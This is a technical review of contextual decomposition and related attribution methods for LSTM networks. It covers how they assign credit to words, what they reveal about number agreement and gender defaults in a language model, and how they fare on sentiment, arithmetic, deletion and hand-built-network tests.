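*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) provides the best case for context independence. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT classifiers treated the names of social groups as signs of hate speech regardless of context, which is a question about the model in general. SOC put "muslim" and "mexican" among the 20 words with the highest average scores. The researchers then retrained the classifier with a penalty on the squared SOC scores of such words. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 90.1% on 12,500 newspaper articles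 that mentioned these groups, which the researchers assumed were not hateful. The F1 score for detecting hate speech, which combines precision and recall, fell from 67.9 to 66.7.

A penalty based on occlusion without sampling gave almost the same accuracy on the articles (89.4%) but a lower F1 score (64.1). Sampling may have helped the classifier keep using the context around these words, although F1 scores varied by more than three points between training runs.

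## Which interactions should count towards the words in focus?

Sampling other contexts is one way to give a phrase some credit for its interactions with the words around it. In 2019, Jumelet and colleagues proposed another way, which uses only the actual sentence. Their generalised contextual decomposition runs the same recursion as the original, but the user chooses an interaction set, which specifies which products of gates and memory count as in focus. They switched between sets to try to find out why a language model predicts a singular or plural verb, or "he" or "she".

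### Fifteen products, sorted four ways

Each of the 15 products in the cell update has a gate factor, which controls how much gets through, and a content factor, which is the old memory or new candidate. In the table, "yes" means that a product goes to $\beta^c$, and all the others go to $\gamma^c$.

| Gate × content | Products | 2018 rule | Main 2019 rule | Biases only | Without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
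| In focus × in focus | $f^\beta \odot \beta^c$, $i^\beta \odot g^\beta$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| In focus and bias, either way round | $f^b \odot \beta^c$, $i^b \odot g^\beta$, $i^\beta \odot g^b$ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Out of focus × in focus | $f^\gamma \odot \beta^c$, $i^\gamma \odot g^\beta$ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| In focus × out of focus | $f^\beta \odot \gamma^c$, $i^\beta \odot g^\gamma$ | no | no | no | no |
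| Out of focus × out of focus | $f^\gamma \odot \gamma^c$, $i^\gamma \odot g^\gamma$ | no | no | no | no |
| Out of focus and bias, either way round | $f^b \odot \gamma^c$, $i^b \odot g^\gamma$, $i^\gamma \odot g^b$ | no | no | no | no |
| Bias × bias | $i^b \odot g^b$ | no | if the current word is in focus | yes | no |

The original rule keeps the five products in the first two rows. The main 2019 rule adds the two in the third row, and also the bias product when the current word is in focus. With these additions most of the shares recombine into whole gates:

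$$\beta^c_t = f_t \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g^\beta_t + i^\beta_t \odot g^b_t + s_t\, i^b_t \odot g^b_t$$

So the phrase's memory now passes through the same forget gate as the rest of the memory.

This fixes an odd result of the 2018 rule. Suppose a review begins "The acting is superb, but", and "but" lowers a forget gate from its default of 0.73 to 0.01, so the network loses 99% of what "superb" stored there. If "superb" has no effect on the gate, the 2018 rule still multiplies the stored value by 0.73, because it assigns the loss due to "but" to $\gamma^c$. The 2019 rule multiplies the stored value by 0.01.

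### Why content gets the credit

The third and fourth rows of the table both mix words in focus with other words, but the 2019 rule keeps only the third. Jumelet and colleagues argue that the words in focus shouldn't get credit for all of their interactions with other words, but that excluding all of these interactions loses relevant information. In "The boys near the car greet", the rule therefore counts the products in which the gates of later words act on what "boys" stored. It excludes those in which "boys" opens or closes a gate on the content of "car". Jumelet and colleagues took this asymmetry from a 2017 method by Leila Arras and colleagues, which passes relevance backwards through an LSTM and gives none of it to the gates.

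The one-unit network with inputs 1 and −1 shows the effect. With word one in focus, the 2018 rule gives $\beta^c_2$ = 0.489. The 2019 rule also counts the two products in which word two's gates reduce word one's content, and the result falls to 0.290. With word two in focus, the figure goes from −0.220 to −0.291. The two words' parts now add up to the whole cell state, −0.0005, because each product that contains both words goes to the word that supplied the content. (The sum is exact here because the network has only two words and no biases.)

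The 2019 rule suits verb agreement, where the question is which word supplied the grammatical number. It handles negation less well. If "not" closes the input gate on "good", the rule attributes the loss to "good" and none of it to "not", the same problem that Murdoch and Szlam's cell decomposition had. A word that clears the memory without storing anything itself, like the imagined "but", still scores zero. No single set of interactions seems right for every question, which is a good reason to let users choose the set.

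### Isolating the biases

The last two columns of the table are for studying the biases. In the "biases only" set, every word is out of focus and the bias product always goes to $\beta^c$. The words still open and close gates on whatever the biases have stored. The LSTM's initial states also count as in focus, since Jumelet and colleagues regard them as part of the model's bias. These states follow the end of a sentence, so "biases only" also includes information that a sentence has just ended.

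The other set keeps a phrase in focus but drops every product with a bias. In the notation above, this leaves

$$\beta^c_t = (f_t - f^b_t) \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + (i_t - i^b_t) \odot g^\beta_t.$$

This removes more than the learned biases if the bias share includes the sigmoid's value at zero, as it does in the 2018 code. The one-unit network has no biases, but the "bias" share of each gate is still 0.5. At the second word the forget gate is 0.347, so the formula multiplies word one's memory by 0.347 − 0.5 = −0.153, which reverses its sign. The same reversal would happen in a real network when a gate falls below its bias share. Results from this set therefore need more caution than its name suggests.

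### The output gate and the diagNNose library

Jumelet and colleagues also divide the output gate, using the formula that omits the tanh of the cell state. In the one-unit network, the omission would only change word one's score from 0.165 to 0.170 under the main 2019 rule. It would matter where the cell state is large, since tanh never exceeds 1.

The omission is probably a slip in the printed formula. The paper's code was released in diagNNose. A later version of diagNNose has special rules for a few operations, such as addition and multiplication, and uses Shapley values to split the output of most other functions. Tanh has no special rule, so this version splits tanh($c_t$) the same way when an LSTM computes it. However, this version replaced code written specifically for LSTMs, so it doesn't prove that the 2019 experiments included the tanh.

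Jumelet (2020) presents the *diagNNose* library as the first implementation of contextual decomposition that doesn't depend on a fixed model structure. It wraps the operations of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, and splits each result as the model runs. It can also record a model's activations, train small classifiers to look for linguistic information in them, and run ready-made grammar tests. According to the diagnnose documentation, the class for the generalised method replaces only the multiplication operation of the class for step-by-step Shapley values, so the main difference between the two methods is the rule for sorting products.

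The diagNNose library uses another convention for biases. When a word is in focus, it puts all the biases in the out-of-focus part. It measures the biases' contribution in a separate run, with the biases in focus and every word out of focus. The contributions from these separate runs need not add up to the model's output. For example, if a tanh has three inputs of 1 and each is split in turn against the other two, each gets a share of 0.396. The shares total 1.189, but the tanh's output is 0.995. Tracking all three inputs at once avoids this mismatch but takes much more computation.

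### Singular and plural verbs

Jumelet and colleagues applied the method to a published two-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. They report similar results for a second, older language model.

The first test was number agreement. After "The boys near the car", the model should give "greet" a higher probability than "greets". The singular noun "car" makes this harder because it is closer to the verb than "boys" is. The test sentences follow fixed templates, so every combination of singular and plural nouns is available.

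For each sentence, Jumelet and colleagues also compared the logits of the two verb forms using only the part due to the subject, and then using only the part due to the biases. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the correct form had the higher logit. These figures average the shares over all orders and include the output bias.

| Subject | Between subject and verb | Whole model | Subject only | Biases only |
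|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | nothing | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 |
| Singular | singular noun | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 |
| Singular | plural noun | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 |
| Singular | name | 99.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 |
| Plural | nothing | 100 | 100 | 32.7 |
| Plural | singular noun | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Plural | plural noun | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 |
| Plural | name | 68.9 | 98.3 | 1.3 |

For plural subjects, keeping only the subject's part removes nearly all the errors. Accuracy rises from 92.0% to 100% when a singular noun comes between subject and verb, and from 68.9% to 98.3% when a name does, as in "The women near John remember". For singular subjects, accuracy mostly falls, so some of the model's support for singular verbs must come from elsewhere. It seems to come from the biases, which on their own almost always favour the singular verb, whatever the subject (last column).

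Jumelet and colleagues call this default reasoning. The model predicts a singular verb unless a plural subject provides enough evidence against it. When they plotted how much each word contributed to each verb's logit, plural subjects contributed strongly to plural verbs, while words with no grammatical number also contributed to singular verbs.

The output bias is higher on average for plural verbs, which works against the preference for singular ones. Without it, the accuracy of the subject's part rises from 73.3% to 91.3% on the simplest singular sentences, and from 90.3% to 99.3% when a plural noun comes between the subject and the verb. So singular subjects do favour singular verbs in most cases, and much of their apparent weakness in the table comes from a plural preference in the last layer. The preference for the singular comes from the gates. When only the biases count, leaving out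 the output bias lowers accuracy on the simplest plural sentences from 32.7% to 7.7%.

### A default for the rarer form?

Jumelet and colleagues found that the model defaults to the singular, even though the plural forms of the test verbs occurred more than five times as often in the training text. The output bias reflects this frequency, but the LSTM's gates favour the singular.

English grammar may explain part of the puzzle. The plural form "greet" is also the infinitive, so a count of the word includes "to greet", "will greet" and "did not greet". A language model needs a high output bias for such a common word, but after a noun phrase like "the boy" or "the boys", only the frequency of verbs that agree with a subject is relevant. Jumelet and colleagues don't say whether their count excluded infinitives. If it didn't, singular verbs could be more common than plural ones in the positions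 tested.

A later study casts more doubt on a general singular default. In *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) trained new LSTMs of the same size on English and Dutch Wikipedia text. They measured how often a subject's score was higher for the matching verb form than for the other. In English sentences where the subject and verb were adjacent or had a noun or a name between them, the score favoured the matching form for 93% to 97% of singular subjects but only 13% to 60% of plural ones. In the corresponding Dutch sentences, the figures were between 48% and 71% for both singular and plural subjects.

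Kersten and colleagues compare their low scores for plural subjects to the earlier default reasoning, but the pattern in the English LSTM is almost the reverse. In the 2019 study, a plural subject's part nearly always favoured the right verb, whereas in the 2021 study it often favoured the wrong one, even in the simplest plural sentences, where the whole model was right 96.3% of the time. The models' accuracy also showed no bias towards singular verbs, and Kersten and colleagues left the cause open. They used new models and a later implementation in diagNNose, and either could be responsible.

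### "He" and "she"

The second test concerned pronouns. In "The father likes the woman, because", both "he" and "she" are good continuations, so accuracy can't show whether the model connects each pronoun with the right person. Jumelet and colleagues instead looked at the part of the hidden state due to each person and checked which pronoun it favoured.

They built 500 sentences for each combination of male and female subjects and objects. One collection used unambiguous words such as "king" and "bride". The other used job titles that apply to anyone but have a stereotyped gender, such as "doctor" and "nurse". The table gives the percentage of sentences in which "he" scored higher than "she". The whole model's scores include its output bias, but the scores for the subject and object leave it out.

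| Subject, object | Whole model | Subject only | Object only | Whole model (job titles) | Subject only (job titles) | Object only (job titles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, male | 100 | 93.2 | 97.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Male, female | 58.6 | 86.4 | 0.8 | 94.6 | 99.6 | 84.0 |
| Female, male | 37.0 | 0.6 | 97.2 | 88.8 | 77.4 | 100 |
| Female, female | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 84.6 | 75.6 | 84.0 |

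When the words are unambiguous, each person's part clearly favours the right pronoun. When the two people have different genders, the model slightly prefers the pronoun that matches the subject, even though the object is closer.

Job titles, by contrast, mostly favour "he" whatever their stereotype. Stereotypically male jobs almost always do, and stereotypically female jobs do in about 75% to 85% of sentences. Even with two stereotypically female jobs, the whole model favours "he" 84.6% of the time. Jumelet and colleagues describe the model as treating a doctor as male without treating a nurse as female.

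The biases alone favoured "he" in every condition. Without the output bias, they favoured it in 85% to 98% of sentences. The output bias is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", a gap of 1.66 that by itself would make "he" about five times as likely. The default here is also the more common word, as "he" occurs nearly four times as often as "she" in the training text. But Jumelet and colleagues conclude that a default doesn't depend directly on frequency, though they add that confirming this would take a wider range of models.

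The low scores for female job titles don't show how the model represents those titles. Under the main 2019 rule, the part assigned to a phrase includes its products with the biases, and also the product of the biases with each other at each of its words. Since the biases favour "he", a title with no gender information could receive a male score. Jumelet and colleagues didn't report pronoun results without the bias products, which would have helped to show whether the low scores come from the titles or from the biases.

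One of their plots is also flawed because it compares each phrase's share of the logit for "he" with its share of the logit for "she". If a phrase adds 2 to both logits, and the logits are 10 and 8, its shares are 0.20 and 0.25, so it appears to favour "she" although it has no effect on the difference between the logits. Adding the same number to every logit would also change these shares without changing any probability. The plot showed a stronger effect for female words than for male ones, and the higher output bias of "he" could have contributed to that by making shares of its logit smaller. The percentages in the table avoid this problem because they compare the two logits' parts directly.

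### How much depends on the treatment of biases

Jumelet and colleagues did not discover how much the order of the terms mattered until after their paper had been reviewed. They had originally counted the bias first, as in 2018. They then recalculated everything, averaging over all orders, and published both sets of results.

The largest differences appear when only the subject's part counts and every product with a bias is left out. The next table gives the percentage of sentences in which this part predicted the singular verb. For plural subjects, this is 100 minus the reported accuracy. All figures include the output bias.

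| Between subject and verb | Bias first, singular subject | Bias first, plural subject | All orders, singular subject | All orders, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 34.3 | 69.7 | 0 |
| Singular noun | 14.8 | 17.3 | 72.7 | 0 |
| Plural noun | 14.3 | 19.0 | 60.5 | 0.2 |
| Name | 12.4 | 18.0 | 76.2 | 0.1 |

If all orders are averaged, the subject's number makes a large difference to the verb. If the bias comes first, the difference is very small and goes in the wrong direction. In the simplest sentences, the part attributed to the subject then supports a singular verb less often after "boy" than after "boys".

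Jumelet and colleagues say that the pattern remains the same because singular accuracy depends more on the biases under either convention. That is true of the accuracies, but the accuracies alone don't reveal an important change. With the bias first, the calculation chooses plural verbs about 82% of the time after plural subjects and about 86% of the time after singular ones, so the 82% accuracy isn't evidence that plural subjects support plural verbs. One possible explanation is that the in-focus part is small, which would leave the decision largely to the output bias, which favours plural verbs on average. Sign reversals like those in the one-unit network could also explain why singular subjects do worse than plural ones, but neither explanation has been tested directly.

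The results for the main rule, which keeps the products with biases, change less between conventions. Under both, the subject's part chooses the right plural verb at least 98% of the time. For singular subjects with nothing before the verb, its accuracy is 100% with the bias first and 73.3% with all orders averaged. The original convention therefore doesn't produce the drop that seemed to show that the model needs more than the subject's part to get the simplest singular sentences right. The biases strongly favor singular verbs under both conventions.

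So their conclusion about the biases still holds after the change, for this model and this definition of a bias's contribution. But whether a singular subject by itself favours a singular verb depends on the convention.

### Is keeping only β a causal test?

Jumelet and colleagues describe β as the part of the network's activity "caused" by the phrase, and interpret the rise in accuracy for plural subjects as "a strong causal relation" between subject and verb. They argue that removing everything else should help by removing distractions if the model relies on the subject, but should not help if it relies on other cues.

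However, the LSTM also processes the other words, and they influence β. Feeding only β to the output layer shows what that layer would output given β alone, but not what hidden state the LSTM would have reached without the other words.

A simpler causal test is to replace "boys" with "boy" and run the model again. The agreement sentences already provide this comparison. When nothing comes between the subject and the verb, the whole model is right 100% of the time for both singular and plural subjects, so changing the number of the subject changes the preferred verb. Singular subjects therefore matter too, even if the decomposition attributes much of the preference for singular verbs to the biases.

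The claim that singular verbs are the network's "default" is harder to test. As in the one-unit network, shifting every word's input and adjusting the biases to compensate could move credit for singular verbs from the biases to the words without changing any prediction. A default in this sense therefore depends partly on how training happened to split the computation between the biases and the word inputs.

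A test of behaviour avoids this difficulty. For number, one could use nouns with the same singular and plural form, such as "the sheep", and see which verb the model prefers. For pronouns, the job titles already provide such a test, since they don't specify a gender. The whole model's output shows a preference for "he" after two stereotypically female jobs, so the evidence for a male default in this model doesn't depend on how we sort the 15 products.

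## How well do the scores hold up when tested?

Nobody knows how much each word really contributed to a trained LSTM's prediction, so there is no answer sheet for checking the scores. Researchers compare them with something else that they can measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes this as an open problem, because the substitutes rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. The main ones are:

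| What the scores are compared with | What a good match shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of a linear model | The scores are roughly right about which words are positive and which are negative | Whether they reflect context, which the linear model ignores |
| Human ratings of phrases | The scores make sense to people | Whether the model reads the phrases as people do |
| The effect of deleting words | Words with high scores affect the output | How far the effect comes from the damage to the sentence |
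| A task with a known answer | The scores pick out the inputs that matter | Whether the method also works on messier tasks |
| A network with a known mechanism | The scores match what the network computes | Whether trained networks compute in the same way |

### The 2018 sentiment tests

Murdoch and colleagues relied on the first two comparisons. They trained one LSTM on the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where it reached 87.2% accuracy, and another on 560,000 Yelp reviews, where it reached 95.4%. The Yelp reviews were labelled positive if they gave four or five stars and negative if they gave one or two. Logistic regression models did almost as well, with 83.2% on the treebank and 94.3% on Yelp.

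Murdoch and colleagues correlated the coefficients of these linear models with the word scores that each method extracted from the LSTM. The last column of the table shows the results of a test on long phrases, described below.

| Method | Words, treebank | Words, Yelp | Long phrases, treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |
| Occlusion | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
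| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |

For single words, contextual decomposition came first on the treebank, slightly ahead of integrated gradients, and second on Yelp, behind cell decomposition. This is a reasonable minimum test because the LSTMs were only a little more accurate than the linear models, so the two kinds of model probably agree about most words. A method that scored "awful" as praise would be easy to spot.

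Beyond that minimum, a higher correlation isn't necessarily better, because a linear model, unlike an LSTM, can't treat the same word differently in different sentences. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, call the test inadequate for this reason.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the simpler methods. Murdoch and colleagues took the gradient of the predicted probability, which hardly changes once the model is confident, while contextual decomposition works with logits. If a word has the same effect on the logit in two reviews, its gradient score is 25 times smaller in a review with a probability of 0.99 than in one with a probability of 0.5. This adds a lot of variation to the gradient scores that is unrelated to the word. Occlusion has a similar problem if it measures the change in log probability, as Murdoch and colleagues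 describe it. When Jin and colleagues later ran the word test on their own treebank LSTM, occlusion did slightly better than contextual decomposition.

### Phrases that disagree with their surroundings

The other 2018 tests are closer to the method's purpose. One uses a Yelp review containing "used to be my favorite". The phrase is a complaint, although "favorite" is strongly positive by itself, with a linear coefficient in the 93rd percentile. The four older methods scored "favorite" as neutral or highly negative, while contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

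To see whether this was typical, Murdoch and colleagues searched the Yelp reviews for phrases of up to five words that a linear model rated strongly positive or negative, and that contained a shorter phrase of the opposite sentiment. The older methods gave the positive and negative shorter phrases nearly identical distributions of scores, while contextual decomposition gave them clearly separate ones.

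They then used the treebank's human ratings to find longer phrases that had the opposite rating to the review as a whole and made up between one third and two thirds of it. One review, for example, begins "It's easy to love Robin Tunney" and ends by complaining that "it gets harder and harder to understand her choices". Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases in negative reviews.

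The last column of the table measures how well each method separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, using a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest value, over all cut-off scores, of the proportion of negative phrases below the cut-off minus the proportion of positive phrases below it. For example, if the best cut-off had 85% of the negative phrases and 11% of the positive ones below it, the statistic would be 0.74. It is 1 when every negative phrase scores lower than every positive one. Cell decomposition got 0 because its distributions were reversed, with higher scores for the negative phrases.

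These results show that contextual decomposition can find praise inside a negative review, but they don't show that the other methods were wrong about the LSTM. Occlusion measures how removing a phrase changes the LSTM's prediction for the text around it. If removing "favorite" from "used to be my favorite" made the prediction less negative, occlusion would be right to give "favorite" a negative score. The test favors scores that match a phrase's own meaning, even when the surrounding words change that meaning.

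The test also lacked a simple baseline: running the LSTM on the phrase alone. This should do well on such a test, and in Jin and colleagues' later experiments it agreed with human phrase ratings better than contextual decomposition did. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard, because an LSTM that misclassifies one review in eight must get some phrases wrong, and a faithful score for those phrases should differ from the human rating.

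Murdoch and colleagues also averaged the vector $\beta_T$ for each word and two-part phrase, then listed the words and phrases with the most similar averages. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", and those of "very funny" included "surprisingly sweet". They reasonably present these lists as anecdotal evidence.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The 2018 comparison left out layer-wise relevance propagation, a method first developed for image classifiers that had already been adapted to LSTMs. The method starts with the score of one class, called the relevance of the output, and works backwards through the network. It distributes each layer's relevance to the layer below, keeping the total the same, until all of it reaches the inputs.

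In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the sum. If input $i$ has the value $z_i$ and the weight $w_{ij}$ to output $j$, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(z_j)} R_j,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose an output of 3 is the sum of 4 and −1, and has a relevance of 6. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the inputs receive 8 and −2. A sigmoid or tanh passes its relevance on unchanged, so the method has no need of the shares that contextual decomposition computes.

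The products in an LSTM need an extra rule. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed giving all the relevance of a product to the content and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate already determines how much relevance the product receives from above, because it controls how much of the content gets through. Jumelet and colleagues later borrowed this rule.

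Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, later gave a mathematical argument for the rule. When the content is zero, changing the gate leaves their product at zero, so a first-order expansion around that point gives the gate no credit. This justifies the rule only if you accept zero content as the starting point. The tanh in a standard LSTM also makes the expansion inexact.

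In the one-unit network with inputs 1 and −1, relevance propagation without $\epsilon$ gives the words scores of 0.107 and −0.107, which add up to the output. Contextual decomposition gives them 0.157 and −0.075, which do not add up to the output. An overview table by Arras, Osman and colleagues correctly lists the word scores from relevance propagation as adding up to the prediction (apart from what the biases and $\epsilon$ absorb), but wrongly lists those from contextual decomposition as doing so too.

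Relevance propagation is also faster, because it scores every word with one forward and one backward pass, while contextual decomposition needs a separate run for each word. But relevance propagation can only score a phrase like "very good" by adding up the scores of its words, rather than scoring the phrase as a unit.

### Arithmetic with a known answer

Arras, Osman and colleagues wanted tasks simple enough that the right scores would be obvious. They gave LSTMs sequences of random numbers, with only two numbers in each sequence that mattered. Each step had two slots, one for the important numbers and one for the rest. One task was to add the two important numbers, and the other was to subtract the second from the first.

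The networks had one memory cell and 17 learned parameters. For each task, the researchers trained 50 networks on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14 steps. All 50 were almost perfect, with a mean squared error below 0.0001. A good explanation should therefore give each important number a score that rises or falls in line with its value, and give the other numbers a score of zero.

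On the addition task, contextual decomposition's scores had a correlation of 99.997% with each of the two numbers, and 99.9% of the total score (ignoring signs) went to those numbers. Occlusion, gradient times input and the 2017 version of relevance propagation did about as well.

Subtraction went very differently. The table gives averages over the 50 networks, in per cent:

| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of total score on the two numbers |
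|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| Gradient times input | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Relevance propagation, nothing to gates | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Relevance propagation, half to gates | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| Relevance propagation, proportional to values | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |
| Occlusion | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |

Contextual decomposition gave about half of the total score to numbers that the network should ignore. Its scores for the first number had the wrong sign on average, but they varied a lot between networks, with a standard deviation of 39 points.

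Arras and colleagues point out that a network can add two numbers without storing which came first, but to subtract them it has to use its gates to store the order. They suggest that contextual decomposition fails because the gates saturate, or become almost fully open or closed, which makes the division into shares inaccurate.

The 2018 sorting rule retains stored values at the forget gate's default rate even when other inputs close the gate. Saturation can make this known weakness worse, although the shares still add up. For example, if the gate has a bias of 4 and receives −8 from out-of-focus values, the network keeps less than 2% of its memory, while the rule can leave 98% of it in $\beta^c$, the chosen words' share. The gap would be smaller with less saturated gates.

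The 2018 sorting rule may also fail because it assigns products that involve two numbers to $\gamma$. The network subtracts a number only because another one came before it, so some of the second number's effect probably lies in those products. If so, the 2019 rule of Jumelet and colleagues should do better, because it credits such products to the number the content came from, as the successful version of relevance propagation does. This is a guess, since Arras and colleagues tested only the 2018 method, but it would be easy to check.

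Occlusion has a different weakness here. Every training example contained two important numbers, and Arras and colleagues suspect that blanking one makes the network's output unreliable.

Arras and colleagues treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient, which seems fair to me because a 17-parameter network that subtracts two numbers is a much easier case than a sentiment classifier. But the test strongly favors gradient times input. The correct answer is linear, with slopes of 1 and −1, so any network that has learned the task smoothly will have nearly the right gradients, which is not guaranteed for language tasks.

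Relevance propagation, the method that did best, also has problems. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that it does worse on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM has more memory cells, perhaps because the gates then store some of the numbers' values. They also describe a simple game in which coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. In their LSTM, which had no forget or output gate, picking up the moneybag opened the input gate for later coins. Because the method gives gates no relevance, the moneybag scored zero, even though no coin would have counted without it. The two rules that failed at subtraction, one giving half the relevance to gates and the other dividing it in proportion to values, did assign relevance to the moneybag.

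Contextual decomposition has much the same blind spot for inputs that act only through a gate, like the imagined "but" that clears the memory.

### Deleting words

Arras, Osman and colleagues ran their test on real text with an existing LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions. The LSTM sorted treebank reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 46.3% accuracy. They scored the words in 1,849 sentences of at least ten words, using the correct class for each sentence, and then deleted up to three words from each sentence.

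If the LSTM had classified a sentence correctly, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring words first, which should lower accuracy. If it had been wrong, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first, which should raise accuracy. In the table, 0 is the effect of deleting random words, and 100 is the effect of deleting the words chosen by occlusion, measured in probabilities.

| Method | Highest-scoring words first | Lowest-scoring words first |
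|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (probabilities) | 100 | 100 |
| Relevance propagation, nothing to gates | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion (logits) | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Relevance propagation, proportional to values | 15 | 11 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |

Contextual decomposition was about as good as the best methods at finding words that supported the correct class. The gap between 92 and 97 means little, because standard deviations in that column are as high as 16 points. The method was weaker at finding words that misled the model. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* shows the same pattern when up to five words are deleted.

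The method that failed at subtraction did well on sentiment, while gradient times input did well on subtraction and poorly on sentiment. One explanation is that sentiment depends less on word order. The linear models in the 2018 study classified 83% of treebank reviews correctly without using word order, and in that respect sentiment is more like addition than subtraction.

A score of 100 means matching occlusion, not a perfect result. Arras and colleagues use occlusion as the benchmark because it chooses words by the effect of blanking them, which is almost what the test measures. Deleting a word also removes its interactions with the rest of the sentence, which $\beta$ leaves out. $\beta$ would therefore be expected to score below 100 even if it were exactly what it is supposed to be.

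Deleting words also produces broken sentences, and some of the change in the output may come from the bad grammar. This may not matter much for sentiment. *F-Fidelity* (2024) compared ordinary deletion tests with versions designed to correct for unnatural inputs. On the two-class treebank and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the two kinds of test gave almost the same results, for both LSTMs and transformers. On one collection of time series, however, the ordinary test couldn't distinguish between different explanations of an LSTM.

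Two methods can tie on a deletion test and still disagree. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examined neural networks that plan delivery routes. Three gradient-based methods were within 0.02 of each other in how often deleting the top-scoring item changed the network's decision, but they disagreed about which kind of information mattered most.

Arras, Osman and colleagues changed one line of Murdoch's released code so that the words in focus no longer included the word at the end index. This improved the results of contextual decomposition in all their experiments. Anyone using that code to score single words should check that each score doesn't also cover the next word.

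### Networks built by hand

Arithmetic tasks have a known answer, but researchers still don't know how a trained network arrives at it. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting every weight by hand. Hao tested occlusion, relevance propagation and three gradient-based methods on these networks and found that each method failed in at least one case.

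The simplest network checks whether a string has more a's than b's. Its gates are always open, and its one memory cell goes up by 0.462 for each "a" and down by the same amount for each "b". On "aabb" the count returns to zero, and relevance propagation gives every letter a score of zero. This happens because the method divides by the value of the memory cell, and when that value is close to zero, $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator. Hao made the gates slightly less open to test how sensitive this result was. With gates at about 0.999, the network was still right every time, and 22% of the test strings had blank scores where the letters balanced. With gates almost exactly at 1, 99.8% did.

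Hao suggested contextual decomposition as a candidate for future tests but didn't try it. For the counting network, the answer follows from the equations. Each gate depends only on a constant, so its whole value is the bias share, and the candidate has no bias. With one "a" of "aabb" in focus, $\beta^c$ is 0.462 and $\gamma^c$ is −0.462. The share of the final tanh is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(0.462) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(0) - \tanh(-0.462)\right] = 0.432.$$

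Each "a" therefore gets 0.432 and each "b" gets −0.432, which matches how the network works. This network is the easiest of Hao's, since its gates never change and no letter affects how the network processes another.

In the harder cases, the network looks for certain pairs of letters, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. Hao built two networks for this task. One keeps counts, and the other clears its memory at every step and carries only a summary of what it has seen so far. Both give the same answer for every string, but the explanation methods gave very different results for them. Hao repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter until no pair was left. The table shows how much of the string was deleted on average, so lower is better.

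| Method | Counting network (%) | Summary network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |

On the summary network, relevance propagation gave a score only to the last letter and did no better than chance. This is a serious problem for anyone explaining a trained LSTM, because they can't tell from its accuracy which kind of mechanism it uses. Contextual decomposition would probably have difficulty with the summary network too. When the forget gate clears the memory at every step, an earlier word can contribute only through the shares of later gates and candidates, which are the parts of the method that depend most on convention.

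In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small LSTMs and transformers on artificial languages until the networks made no mistakes, which suggests that they had learned the actual rules. In one language, the first two symbols had to be identical. Some methods for measuring interactions recovered the rules under the right settings, but results varied widely, and success on artificial languages didn't necessarily carry over to a large language model.

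They left out contextual decomposition because, they say, its extensions allow only neighbouring words to interact. But the method also works on sets of words that aren't next to each other, so it could be tested this way.

### Newer tests

Evaluations published in 2025 and 2026 mostly cover explanation methods such as gradients, occlusion and relevance propagation rather than contextual decomposition, but they provide some evidence about which tests to trust.

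*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) tested explanations of networks that predict how long an aircraft engine will last. For an LSTM, deleting the 20% of the input with the highest scores moved the prediction by about 35 flight cycles, whether the scores came from integrated gradients or occlusion. For a transformer's attention weights, the figure was 13. All the methods were equally stable when the input changed slightly, with correlations of about 0.98, so stability did not indicate which scores affected the prediction. Retraining the LSTM from a different random start changed the explanations considerably, with a correlation between old and new scores of 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. The 2018 sentiment results came from one LSTM per data set, so they don't show how much the scores vary with the random start.

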